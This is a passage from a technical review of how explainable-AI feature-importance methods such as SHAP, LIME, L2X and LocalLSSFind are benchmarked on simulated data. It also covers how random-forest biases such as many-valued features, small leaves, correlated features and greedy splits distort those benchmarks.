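$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\bigl|\{f\in R_b:\varphi_j(f)\le k\}\bigr|}{|R_b|}$$

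Suppose 2 of 10 good models in one sample give the feature an importance of at most 0.1, and 6,000 of 10,000 do in another. The estimated probability that the importance is at most 0.1 is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, because each sample counts equally however many good models it has. Repeating this for other thresholds gives a distribution, which shows how much the importance varies as well as its average.

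Donnelly and colleagues report that RID recovered the correct importance rankings in complex simulations where other methods failed. Their theory assumes that models with errors similar to those of the true data-generating process also have similar feature importances. This assumption is less plausible when features are near-duplicates, since a model that uses a noise feature in place of the signal feature it closely matches can predict almost perfectly. RID also requires finding the whole Rashomon set, which is feasible for small decision trees but much harder for forests and boosted models.

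A sample of the best models may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the best tree and the best 100 trees with rankings from 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a banking dataset, the rank correlation with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. The true rankings for these datasets are unknown, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 10,000-tree rankings were right.

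*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) combined real feature columns with outcomes from known functions, so the true global importance of each feature was available for comparison. It checked how often intervals for that importance contained the true value, with a target of 80%. The intervals reached the target only when they accounted for both the choice among good models and the error in estimating importance from a limited sample. The experiments used at most eight features from each dataset to keep the computation fast.

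## Whether a signal feature is important for every case

A local importance score is supposed to change from one case to the next, but many simulations treat the same features as correct for every case. Liang and colleagues, for example, score the rankings for all test cases in a run against a single list of five or six signal features.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of five independent features, and one case has exactly the average value of the first. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so the first feature scores zero. That score is accurate, because the feature's value moved the prediction neither up nor down relative to the average. But that zero counts as a mistake under a global key, because any noise feature with a tiny nonzero score ranks above a signal feature.

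The size of the penalty depends on how much the model overfits. Suppose a fitted linear model has a coefficient of 1 for each signal feature and 0.1 for each noise feature, and all features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A signal feature then has a Shapley value smaller in magnitude than that of a given noise feature in (2/π) arctan(0.1), or 6.3%, of cases, so the exact Shapley values have an average AUROC of 0.94. If the noise coefficients are 0.3, the average AUROC drops to 0.81. Ranking the features by the size of their coefficients, which ignores the individual case, would give an AUROC of 1 in both models. LIME comes close to this ranking if it fits slopes to the raw values, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

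Interactions make the penalty larger. In the linear + LSS formula, each of three terms is nonzero only when *U* and *V* are both positive, so changing *V* has no effect when *U* is negative. If *U* is negative half the time, an average of 1.5 of the six signal features have no effect on a given case. A method that scored these features zero, gave every noise feature a tiny nonzero score and ranked the other signal features above the noise would have an average AUROC of only 0.75.

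This doesn't invalidate the comparison between LMDI+ and TreeSHAP, because the scores of both depend on the case's values and both are penalized. LMDI+ is probably penalized less, since its refit shrinks the scores of noise features. But the AUROC in that comparison measures how well local scores recover a global list of signal features, not how well they identify what mattered for one patient.

### Data with a switch

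An early design with a key that varies by case comes from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*. They introduced L2X, a neural network that learns to pick a fixed number of important features for each case. Their Switch data have ten features. The first comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and determines which of two rules generates the outcome. One rule uses the squares of features 2 to 5, and the other uses a sum of nonlinear functions of features 6 to 9. The key for each case consists of the switch and the four features in the active rule. (The paper gives the sign of the switch one way in the recipe and the other way in the key, so anyone who rebuilds the data should check the code.)

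Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on the data and compared L2X with LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods on 10,000 cases. L2X had the best median rank for the relevant features. However, the median can be ideal even when a method ranks one relevant feature last. Ideally, the five relevant features have ranks 1 to 5, with a median of 3. If a method puts the four active features first and the switch last, their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3.

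Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features differ between cases. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a recipe for the type of data that L2X and INVASE used as benchmarks. It has eleven independent, normally distributed features, and *x*<sub>11</sub> is the switch. In one of the three versions, the probability of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + *f*(*x*)), where

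$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\exp(x_1x_2) & \text{if } x_{11}<0\\ \exp(x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The key therefore contains three features for about half of the cases and five for the rest.

Jethani and colleagues argue that the switch is important in every case, but they found that both methods often miss it. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the version of the data, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. This happens because both methods train one network to select features and a second to predict from the selection. If the first network selects *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that selection itself indicates that *x*<sub>11</sub> was negative, so the second network doesn't need *x*<sub>11</sub> as an input. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to INVASE's training objective leaves the switch out. Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor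 on random selections, which don't depend on the switch's value, and it selected the switch every time. In exchange, up to 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

A predictor can rely entirely on the same leak. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor still identified 96% of the digits. A separate predictor trained on random selections identified 11% from the same pixels, about as many as guessing would. This supports the earlier suspicion that the choice of features in masking tests can reveal the answer to a retrained model.

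Jethani and colleagues give a medical example of a switch. A patient arrives with chest pain, and a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. An explanation that named only the imaging would leave out the troponin result, which is the reason for relying on the imaging.

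Within each half of the data, the key still lists the same relevant features for every case. When *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero, *x*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, but the key still lists *x*<sub>2</sub> as relevant. The switch has no effect on a case if both rules give the same probability.

### A different rule in each leaf

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* extends the idea and tests it on tree ensembles. A known decision tree splits cases with eight features into six leaves, using only the first three features. Each leaf has its own linear rule with three active features. The labeling rule as printed adds up numbers between 0 and 1 and checks whether the sum is at least zero. This would give every case the same label, so the experiment must have used a slightly different rule.

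The experimenters trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, then ran LIME 100 times on one case from each leaf. LIME mostly selected the features that the known tree used for splitting. In several leaves, it selected these in place of the features in the leaf's own rule. For one case, the experimenters then kept LIME's perturbed copies ten times closer to the original. With the forest, LIME recovered the three features of the local rule and dropped the first splitting feature. With gradient boosting, it recovered much of the local signal but still selected the first splitting feature.

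The experiment treats the splitting features as a distraction, although they determine which rule applies, as does the switch that Jethani and colleagues want every explanation to include. Whether the splitting features are important depends on how large a change the user has in mind. A small change usually leaves the case in the same leaf, where only the local rule matters, but a large one can move it to another leaf with a different rule. The width of LIME's sampling determines which size of change its explanation covers, so an answer key based on only one size will count a correct explanation for the other as an error.

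### Keys with a value for every feature

A list of relevant features can't express that one of them barely mattered to a particular case. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore calculates a numerical key. The data have 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the first five features, and the class with the highest score after adding noise is the outcome. For a case in class *c*, the true importance of feature *j* is

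$$a_j=\frac{|w_{c,j}\,(x_j-\bar x_j)|}{\sum_{l}|w_{c,l}\,(x_l-\bar x_l)|}$$

where *w<sub>c,j</sub>* is the weight and *x̄<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's average. If only two features had nonzero weights of 2 and 1, and the case lay 0.1 and 1.5 from their averages, the key would give them 12% and 88% of the importance. A signal feature at its average gets zero, which solves the problem with the global key.

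The formula ignores the other two classes. If a feature has the same weight in all three scores, it can't affect which class scores highest, but it still gets credit. In the other two tasks, Katakam multiplies the feature's value by the slope of the true score at that point, which can give the wrong credit when the score is curved. One score contains sin(*x*<sub>0</sub>), which is 0 at the feature's average and reaches its maximum of 1 at *x*<sub>0</sub> = 1.57. The slope at that maximum is zero, so the key gives the term no credit.

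Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the slopes of a neural network by a matrix that summarises its slopes over all the training cases, then by each feature's distance from its average. In the linear task it gave 6.6% of the importance to noise features, compared with 16.0% for SHAP and 17.2% for LIME. In a task with interactions, the rank correlation with the key was 0.53 for AGOP-IxG, 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. Plain slope times value did worse than AGOP-IxG on both tasks, so similarity to the key doesn't explain AGOP-IxG's lead. Pooling slopes over the training cases probably helps, which would mean global information can improve a local score even when the key is local. All the models were neural networks. The method needs slopes, so it doesn't apply to trees.

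XAI-Bench, the software library of Liu and colleagues, uses exact Shapley values as its answer key. It can calculate them because the distribution of the features is known. For example, if two standardised normal features have a correlation of 0.5, learning that one equals 2 changes the expected value of the other from 0 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 0.75. For each subset of features, the library treats their values as known and averages the trained model's output over the updated distribution of the other features. It then applies the Shapley formula to these averages. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so this is practical only for tables with few features.

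One test used a decision tree and data simulated to resemble a table of wine ratings. Scores from SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that allows for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME. L2X's correlation was −0.11, slightly worse than random numbers, but this is weak evidence against L2X because its scores have no sign and Shapley values do. The test also assumes that Shapley values are the right answer, so it can only measure how well a method estimates them.

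Liu and colleagues calculate their answer key for the trained model. The same calculation on the true formula would give a data target with a separate value for every feature and case. Comparing the two sets of exact values would show how much the model's errors contribute to a method's score.

### Counting only the terms that are on

Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, define local relevance for LSS models. The expected outcome in such a model is

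$$m(x)=b_0+b_1T_1(x)+b_2T_2(x)+\dots+b_JT_J(x)$$

Each *b* is a constant, and each term *T<sub>j</sub>* has its own set of features. The term is 1 if every feature in the set is on the required side of its threshold, and 0 otherwise. A term with several features is relevant to a case only if it equals 1 for that case. A term with one feature is always relevant, because "not above the threshold" is the same as "below the threshold" and both describe the same term.

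The definition is precise, but it can treat a feature as irrelevant for a case even when that feature determined the outcome. Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm if a patient's temperature or pulse is high. In an LSS model whose terms share no features, the alarm is 1 minus a term that is on when both readings are normal. Both features are therefore relevant for patients without an alarm. For a patient whose high temperature set off the alarm, the term is off, so neither feature is relevant.

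Vuk and colleagues propose LocalLSSFind, which looks for groups of features that occur together on the paths of a random forest. For each split on a path, it records the feature and the direction, such as "age above the threshold". It ignores splits with a very small impurity decrease and counts only the first split on each feature. For each group of features with directions, it computes two numbers. The global prevalence is the probability that the whole group appears on a path chosen by picking a random tree and tossing a fair coin at every split. The local prevalence is the share of trees in which the group appears on the path of the case being explained.

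Suppose a tree splits first on A and then, among the cases where A is true, on B. The coin tosses lead to "A true, B true" a quarter of the time. LocalLSSFind doubles this global prevalence once for each feature in the group, which gives 1, so that large groups can be compared fairly with small ones. The local prevalence is 1 for a case with both conditions true, which follows this path, and 0 for any other case. The method first discards any group that contains a smaller one with a high enough global prevalence, then keeps the groups whose global and local prevalences both exceed a threshold.

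Vuk and colleagues prove that, with suitable thresholds, the method finds exactly the locally relevant terms with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. A simpler version for single features has the same guarantee. The proof assumes that features are independent and uniformly distributed, so it doesn't cover the correlated features in most real tables. It also assumes that terms share no features and that every tree uses the whole dataset. The latter assumption excludes ordinary forests with bootstrap samples.

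Their simulations have 20 features and one or two terms of two, three or four features each. The thresholds make each term active for half of the cases. They trained forests of 500 trees on 1,000 or 10,000 samples and examined 100 new test points, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.5 to 5 (a PVE of 0.33 to 0.83). To rank the groups, they multiplied the two prevalences. They then checked how often the top ten groups included every locally relevant term, among test points with at least one such term. TreeSHAP ranked the groups by interaction scores, an extension of Shapley values from single features to groups. It only had to find the right features, whereas LocalLSSFind also had to get the directions right. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the success rates were:

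| Terms | Features per term | LocalLSSFind, 1,000 samples | TreeSHAP, 1,000 samples | LocalLSSFind, 10,000 samples | TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 15.6% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 90.8% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 25.7% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

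LocalLSSFind performs poorly with two long terms because few training cases share a long path with the test case. With 1,000 samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the success rate for two four-feature terms fell from 21% with the global prevalence alone to 17% when the local prevalence was included.

Vuk and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP does not identify the local interactions in an LSS model. They acknowledge that Shapley values divide a prediction among features and need not match the LSS definition, but their simulation doesn't show how much of TreeSHAP's failure comes from this mismatch.

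### TreeSHAP and the AND gate

A small example makes the mismatch visible. Take the earlier model that outputs 1 if two conditions A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, where each is true half the time, independently of the other. If only A is true, the expected output is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with A known, and 0 as soon as B is known. Revealing A first adds 1/4, and revealing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/8. Revealing B subtracts 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its value is −3/8. The table compares these values with two possible keys:

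| A | B | Output | Shapley values of A and B | Relevant by the LSS definition | Output changes if this feature alone changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 3/8 and 3/8 | A and B | A and B |
| true | false | 0 | 1/8 and −3/8 | neither | B |
| false | true | 0 | −3/8 and 1/8 | neither | A |
| false | false | 0 | −1/8 and −1/8 | neither | neither |

In the second row, B has the same absolute Shapley value as in the first, although it is irrelevant under the LSS definition. Suppose a bank approves loans only for applicants with a good income and a good credit history. If an applicant has a good income but a poor history, the Shapley values correctly identify the history as the main reason for the rejection, whereas neither feature is relevant under the LSS definition. The LSS definition makes more sense for a biologist who wants to know in which patients a particular combination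 of genes is active.

Vuk and colleagues ranked groups, so the pair's interaction score matters more for their comparison. This score is the expected output with both features known, minus the expected output with only A known, minus that with only B known, plus that with neither known. In the example, it is 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4 for the four rows, so its absolute size is the same whether the term is on or off. In their simulation with two-feature terms, each condition is true 71% of the time, and the exact score is 0.09 when both are true, −0.21 when one is true and 0.50 when neither is. Even a perfect calculation for a perfect model would therefore give active terms the smallest scores in absolute size, so TreeSHAP's definition predicts its inability to pick them out.

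The definition also explains the zeros in the table for a single four-feature term. When all four conditions hold, exact interaction scores are about 0.125 for each single feature, 0.02 for each pair, 0.004 for each group of three and 0.0006 for the whole term. All 14 smaller groups score higher than the whole term, which is the correct answer, so it ranks 15th and can't appear in the top ten. Even if the ranking excluded single features, it would rank 11th.

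The difference in definition explains only part of TreeSHAP's failure. It doesn't explain the result with one two-feature term, where the correct pair should rank third, behind its two individual features. There are 1,350 possible groups of up to three features, so ten random picks would include the pair 0.7% of the time, and TreeSHAP never did noticeably better than that at any noise level. LocalLSSFind recovered the interaction almost every time, so the forests had learned it. The cause could be spurious interactions in fully grown trees or a problem in how the TreeSHAP scores were calculated or ranked.

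### Telling a difference of definition from an error

*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show how to separate the two. Its method, CLIQUE, replaces one feature of a case with 25 values from across the feature's range and measures the average increase in error, using models trained without that case. If no replacement changes the prediction, the score is exactly zero.

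One of their tests is an AND gate with three features drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the first two are both above −1/3, so each condition holds two thirds of the time, and the third feature is noise. They trained random forests on 400 cases. In their answer key, the first feature is unimportant whenever the second is below −1/3, because changing the first then does not change the outcome. Under this rule, which is in the last column of the table above, a feature can count as important even when the outcome is 0, unlike in the LSS definition.

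They divided each method's scores by its largest absolute score and measured the average distance from zero in cases where the feature had no effect. They used the same measure on two other datasets. In the "corners" data, the outcome is 1 if the first feature is positive and the second is more than 1/4 away from zero. In the regression data, the outcome equals the first feature if the third is positive and the second feature otherwise. Since the formulas and distributions are known, one can also work out the result that exact Shapley values would give for a perfect model:

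| Data and feature | Exact Shapley values, perfect model | SHAP, measured | CLIQUE, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate, first feature | 0.267 | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| Corners, first feature | 0.429 | 0.358 | 0.037 |
| Corners, second feature | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.010 |
| Regression, first feature | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.043 |

For the AND gate, for example, the exact values of the first feature are 1/9 or −2/9 when the second condition fails, and the largest absolute value in any case is 5/9. Dividing their absolute values by 5/9 gives 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.267 because the smaller one is twice as common. The measured results for SHAP are close to the exact ones or slightly below them, so almost all of its apparent error in these tests comes from a difference in definition. Bladen and colleagues write that nonzero scores in such cases are not inherently a flaw of SHAP or LIME, and that the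 comparison is not a general ranking of methods. They also found that LIME captures the local structure well with a much narrower kernel, as in the experiment with a different rule in each leaf.

Another of their simulations points to a real error. It has 100 normally distributed features with correlations of 0.5, and a yes-or-no feature that decides whether the first five or the next five determine the outcome. Exact interventional Shapley values for the first feature are three times as large when the first five determine the outcome as when the next five do. With a neural network trained on 1,000 cases, SHAP showed almost no difference between the two situations. Since the scores should differ by definition, the error must come from the network or from the calculation of the scores.

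The same check would settle the comparison between LocalLSSFind and TreeSHAP. An LSS formula can be written as a small decision tree, so an experimenter could run TreeSHAP on that tree and score the result against the LSS key. Any remaining failures would be due to the definition. The difference between those scores and a trained forest's would be due to error, and it should shrink as the sample grows from 1,000 to 10,000. Repeating the comparison with single features would also help, since that is how most people use TreeSHAP and how Liang and colleagues tested it.

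## Whether tree ensembles learn the signal they are tested on

An explanation method can only recover the signal features that the forest uses, so a low AUROC may result from the forest rather than the method. Decision trees have several known weaknesses that affect which features they use. The effect of each weakness depends on details of the simulation, such as how many distinct values the features have or how many cases a leaf must contain, so the same explanation method can do well in one study and badly in another.

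### Features with many distinct values

A yes-or-no feature can be split in only one way, a numerical feature with 20 distinct values in 19 ways, and a continuous feature measured on 120 cases in 119 ways. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a noise feature with many values has many chances to fit the outcomes by luck. If a random split on noise looked as good as the best signal split 5% of the time, a noise feature with 19 independent splits would have at least one that looked that good 62% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds divide the cases almost identically, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of values.

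Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, designed a test of this bias that later studies reused. It has 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five independent features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the "null case" no feature affects the outcome, so a good importance measure should score all five alike. Over 1,000 runs, MDI strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories. Permutation importance averaged about zero for every feature, but its scores varied most for the feature with 20 categories, which could therefore look important in a single run. They traced the problem to the choice of splits and to bootstrap sampling with replacement, and got reliable results from a forest that used a different splitting criterion and sampled without replacement.

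Small leaves make the bias worse. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues proved that the MDI of all the noise features in a tree adds up, on average, to at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where *n* is the number of cases, *p* the number of features, *d* the maximum depth, *m* the minimum number of cases in a leaf and *C* a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the signal features and of one another. If all the features have a limited number of categories, log(*np*) shrinks to log *p*, because there are fewer splits to choose from.

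In the extreme, a tree splits until all the cases in each leaf have the same outcome, and its impurity decreases add up to the entire variance of the outcome. With a PVE of 0.1, about 90% of that total comes from fitting random noise, and it counts toward the importance of whichever features the algorithm happened to split on.

Li and colleagues also built a harder test with 1,000 cases and 50 features, in which feature *j* has *j* + 1 distinct values. The five signal features come from the first ten, so they have at most 11 values, while the noise features have up to 51. With single-case leaves, MDI had an AUROC of 0.12, far below chance. With at least 100 cases in every leaf, its AUROC rose to 0.63.

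Removing the bias is not enough to find the signal. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a fast correction that makes impurity-based importance unbiased with regard to the number of categories. In the test with 50 features and single-case leaves, a corrected measure of this kind had an AUROC of 0.56, up from 0.12 but only slightly better than a random ranking.

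The design's signal features always have few distinct values, so a method that favoured such features would get a high AUROC even if it didn't detect the signal. Repeating the simulation with signal features from the last ten columns would expose a bias in either direction. Liang and colleagues choose their signal features at random from all the columns, so the bias raises the AUROC in some runs, lowers it in others and partly averages out.

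### Scores that reward overfitting

TreeSHAP scores have a bias similar to MDI's, but weaker. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) showed this with the same five features. In one version, the two-category feature changed the probability of a positive outcome from 0.35 to 0.65, a PVE of 0.09. MDI failed completely to identify this feature. TreeSHAP also favoured the features with many values, but it separated signal from noise moderately well. This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding, in a similar test, that only MDI failed to identify the signal feature.

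Loecher also trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and included each passenger's ID number as a feature. The number has no bearing on survival, yet its SHAP importance was sizeable, and randomly shuffling the numbers made little difference. The error is in the forest, which split on the ID number, so a faithful explanation has to give the number some credit. Loecher instead describes such scores as a violation of missingness, the rule that a missing feature must score zero.

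Explanations also depend on whether the trees trained on the case being explained. Suppose a passenger survived, and many trees use the ID number to separate her from passengers who died. In the trees that trained on her, those splits push the prediction towards survival, because her own outcome helped to set the value of the leaf. In the other trees, they may push it either way. If the ID number moves the prediction by 0.1 in every tree, its average effect is 0.1 when every tree moves it in the same direction. If the directions are independent across 37 trees, the average effect is only about 0.013 in size. Real trees share much of their training data, so their effects cancel less completely.

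Loecher's results for the 50-feature design fit this explanation. SHAP scores had an AUROC of 0.56 when computed from in-bag cases (those in a tree's own training sample), 0.73 from out-of-bag cases, and 0.66 from the usual mixture of the two. Tests of local importance should therefore use explanations of held-out cases, which no tree has trained on, as Liang and colleagues do. Using held-out cases reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, because the forest still contains the splits on noise.

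Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed a correction that shrinks the scores of suspicious features. One version trains two forests on separate parts of the data and uses both to explain the same cases, which only one of the forests has seen in training. For each feature, it then regresses the out-of-sample scores on the in-sample scores and multiplies the in-sample scores by the slope. In a simulation with 240 cases, the two sets of scores agreed closely for the signal feature (*R*² = 0.91) but hardly at all for the noise features (*R*² ≤ 0.05). For one Titanic passenger, the ID number was the second most important feature before the correction and negligible after it. But each feature gets a single multiplier for all cases, so the method can't correct a feature whose effect is real for some cases and spurious for others.

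In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a single forest and calculate how far each feature's score could move if a few cases with unknown outcomes joined its leaves. Two added negative cases would lower the prediction of a leaf with one positive case from 1 to 1/3, but would lower that of a leaf with 100 positive cases only to 0.98. Ranking features by the smallest score these additions could produce therefore penalises features whose importance comes from small leaves.

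Over five repetitions on the 50-feature design with 2,000 cases, this "pessimistic" score had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP, 0.85 for out-of-bag SHAP and 0.79 for Loecher's shrunken scores. Five repetitions are too few to establish differences of 0.01 to 0.03. The shrinkage method had no visible advantage here, despite its success on simpler data.

The three studies used the same formula, but their AUROCs differ greatly:

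| Study | Cases | MDI | SHAP | Out-of-bag SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, single-case leaves | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.55 | – |
| Li and colleagues, leaves of at least 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | – |
| Loecher (2020) | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,000 | – | 0.82 | 0.85 |

These scores are all global, but they still show that an AUROC for "SHAP on random forests" means little without the sample size and the forest's settings.

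### How many features each split can choose from

If none of a node's randomly chosen candidate features is a signal feature, the algorithm has to split on noise. With 100 features, six of them signal features, the probability that *m* random candidates include no signal feature is

$$\frac{\binom{94}{m}}{\binom{100}{m}}=\prod_{i=0}^{5}\frac{100-m-i}{100-i}$$

With 33 candidate features at each node, the first signal feature is absent with probability 67/100. Given that, the second is absent with probability 66/99, and so on down to 62/95 for the sixth. The product is 0.084, so about 8% of nodes have no signal feature to split on. With ten candidates, the probabilities run from 90/100 to 85/95 and their product is 0.522, so about 52% of nodes have none.

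Both numbers follow from the settings of Liang and colleagues, which give each node 33 candidates for numerical outcomes (a third of the features) and ten for yes-or-no outcomes (the square root of the number of features). Their two kinds of simulation therefore differ in the share of features considered at each node as well as in the type of outcome. One of their yes-or-no datasets has 57 features and seven candidates per node. If five features carry the signal, 51% of nodes have no signal feature to choose from. The largest dataset with a numerical outcome has 81 features and 26 candidates per node, so with five signal features, 14% of nodes have none to choose from.

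More candidates don't always help, however. In the 50-feature design, Li and colleagues used ten candidates and Loecher used three, so a node has no signal feature to choose from 31% and 72% of the time, respectively. Yet SHAP's AUROC was higher with three candidates, at 0.66 compared with 0.55. This may be because the signal in this design is very weak and its features have few values. When a signal feature is one of ten candidates, a noise feature with many values usually gives a better split by chance, but this happens less often when there are only three. The studies also used different software, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Varying the number of candidates on the same data would settle the question and show whether the ranking of the explanation methods depends on it.

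### Correlated features share the credit

Suppose a forest predicts an outcome that equals twice feature A, and the table also contains an exact copy of A. If half of the trees use A and the other half use the copy, the forest's prediction is A plus the copy, and each has half the Shapley value A would have alone. If the trees are split evenly among A and four copies, A keeps a fifth of its score and may rank below a much weaker signal feature, or even a noise feature with a few chance splits.

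Copies don't have to be exact for this to happen, because the random choice of candidates gives an inferior substitute many splits. Say the table has 100 features, A is the only signal feature, and A′ is a noise feature correlated with it. Assume that A always gives a better first split than A′, and that A′ always gives a better one than the rest. The algorithm splits on A whenever A is a candidate, and on A′ whenever A′ is a candidate and A isn't. For every 100 trees that start with A, the number that start with A′ is then

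$$100\times\frac{100-m}{99}$$

which is 91 with ten candidates, 68 with 33 and none with all 100. With the square-root setting, a noise feature can therefore get almost as many first splits as the signal feature it resembles.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) reports that importance measures favour correlated features, partly because the algorithm is more likely to select such features when it builds the trees and partly because of how permutation importance shuffles the values. This effect can occur together with dilution, although the two seem opposite at first. The signal feature loses credit to the features correlated with it, and a correlated feature with no effect of its own gains credit that an unrelated noise feature wouldn't get.

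This also changes what the 8% figure means for the simulation in which LMDI+ still ranked the signal features highest despite strong correlation. Its six signal features belong to a group of 50 correlated features. The chance that 33 random candidates miss the whole group is practically zero, so a node with no signal feature among its candidates almost always has a correlated substitute. At a correlation of 0.99, splitting on the substitute barely reduces the forest's accuracy, but it assigns importance to a feature labelled as noise in the answer key.

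Adding copies of a signal feature A one at a time would reveal dilution. If A's own score falls while the total for A and its copies stays the same, the forest has learned the signal and only split the importance among them. Signed Shapley values should be summed before taking absolute values, since two copies can have opposite signs for the same case. Gradient boosting may instead assign most of the importance to A or one of its copies, so the total is a better basis for comparing the two kinds of ensemble.

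### Signals that the first split can't detect

The usual training algorithm is greedy, which means that it picks the best split for the current node without looking ahead. This fails when two features matter only in combination. In an XOR ("exclusive or") problem, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two conditions A and B is true. Take a node with one case for each combination, so that the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their squared distances from the mean of 1/2 add up to 1. After a split on A, each child contains one 0 and one 1 and contributes 1/2, so the impurity decrease given earlier is

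$$\Delta=\frac{1}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\right)=0$$

Splitting on B first also gains nothing. But after the tree has split on A, splitting on B separates the outcomes perfectly and reduces impurity by 1/4 in each child.

A forest can still learn XOR if it splits on A or B by accident. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, two of which form the XOR. Before either of them appears on a path, every unused feature has roughly the same chance of providing the next split. The probability that five splits in a row miss both is

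$$\frac{18}{20}\times\frac{17}{19}\times\frac{16}{18}\times\frac{15}{17}\times\frac{14}{16}=0.55$$

By then, a training set of 320 cases would leave about ten in each node, too few to learn much from. Continuous noise features would make this worse, because trees split on them by chance more often.

Pure XOR may be rare in practice, but the interaction formula, which is common in simulations, has a milder version of the problem. Each pair of features contributes *U* + *UV*. If *U* and *V* are independent and have a mean of zero, *V* raises the outcome when *U* is positive and lowers it when *U* is negative, and the two effects cancel on average. Splitting on *V* first therefore has no expected gain, though splitting on it after *U* does. In the linear + LSS formula, a positive *V* raises the average outcome by the probability that *U* is positive, so the tree can detect *V* even at the first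 split. The interaction formula is therefore harder for the forest to learn, regardless of which method is used to explain the forest.

An experimenter can isolate the greedy search as the cause by replacing XOR with an AND gate and keeping the features and sample size the same. For AND, the first split on A has an expected decrease of 1/16. If the forest learns AND but predicts XOR no better than chance, the failure comes from the search for splits. Forcing the first split to use A should then make XOR easy to learn, which would confirm this.

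### Smooth additive signals

Liang and colleagues cite Tan, Agarwal and Yu for the finding that trees are inefficient at learning sums of smooth functions. The linear formula, a sum of five features, is a simple example. Suppose each feature is spread evenly over an interval. Splitting the interval in half captures 3/4 of that feature's variance, and splitting it into quarters captures 15/16. A single tree needs 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 leaves to split all five features in half, and 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 to split them all into quarters. With 300 training cases, even a tree with 32 leaves has only about nine cases per leaf.

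The sum itself is much simpler, because a model that adds up five step functions with four steps each needs only 15 splits and can estimate every step from all 300 cases. Gradient boosting with one split per tree builds such a model. A random forest smooths the steps by averaging, but each of its trees still has to learn the later features from small groups of cases, where a noise feature can easily give a better split than a signal feature.

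In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) generated datasets with two groups of cases and 400 normally distributed features. For 200 informative features, the group averages differed by 0.25 to 1 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. The other 200 features had the same average in both groups. A random forest trained on 120 cases from each group classified all 60 test cases correctly when the difference was 0.5 or more, but only 80% of them when it was 0.25.

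That 80% looks respectable until one works out what was possible. If the features are independent, the best rule adds up the 200 informative ones. The two groups' totals then differ by 0.25 × √200 = 3.54 standard deviations, and a cutoff halfway between them classifies 96% of cases correctly. This rule requires knowing which features are informative. But even a simple rule that weights all 400 features by the difference between their group averages in the training data should reach about 92%. The training cases therefore contained much more information than the forest extracted. (If the informative features were correlated, both figures would be lower.)

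Comparing a random forest with boosted one-split trees on the same additive data would show how much this weakness affects the feature ranking. If TreeSHAP ranks the signal features much better for the boosted model, the forest was probably the main reason it ranked them poorly before.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

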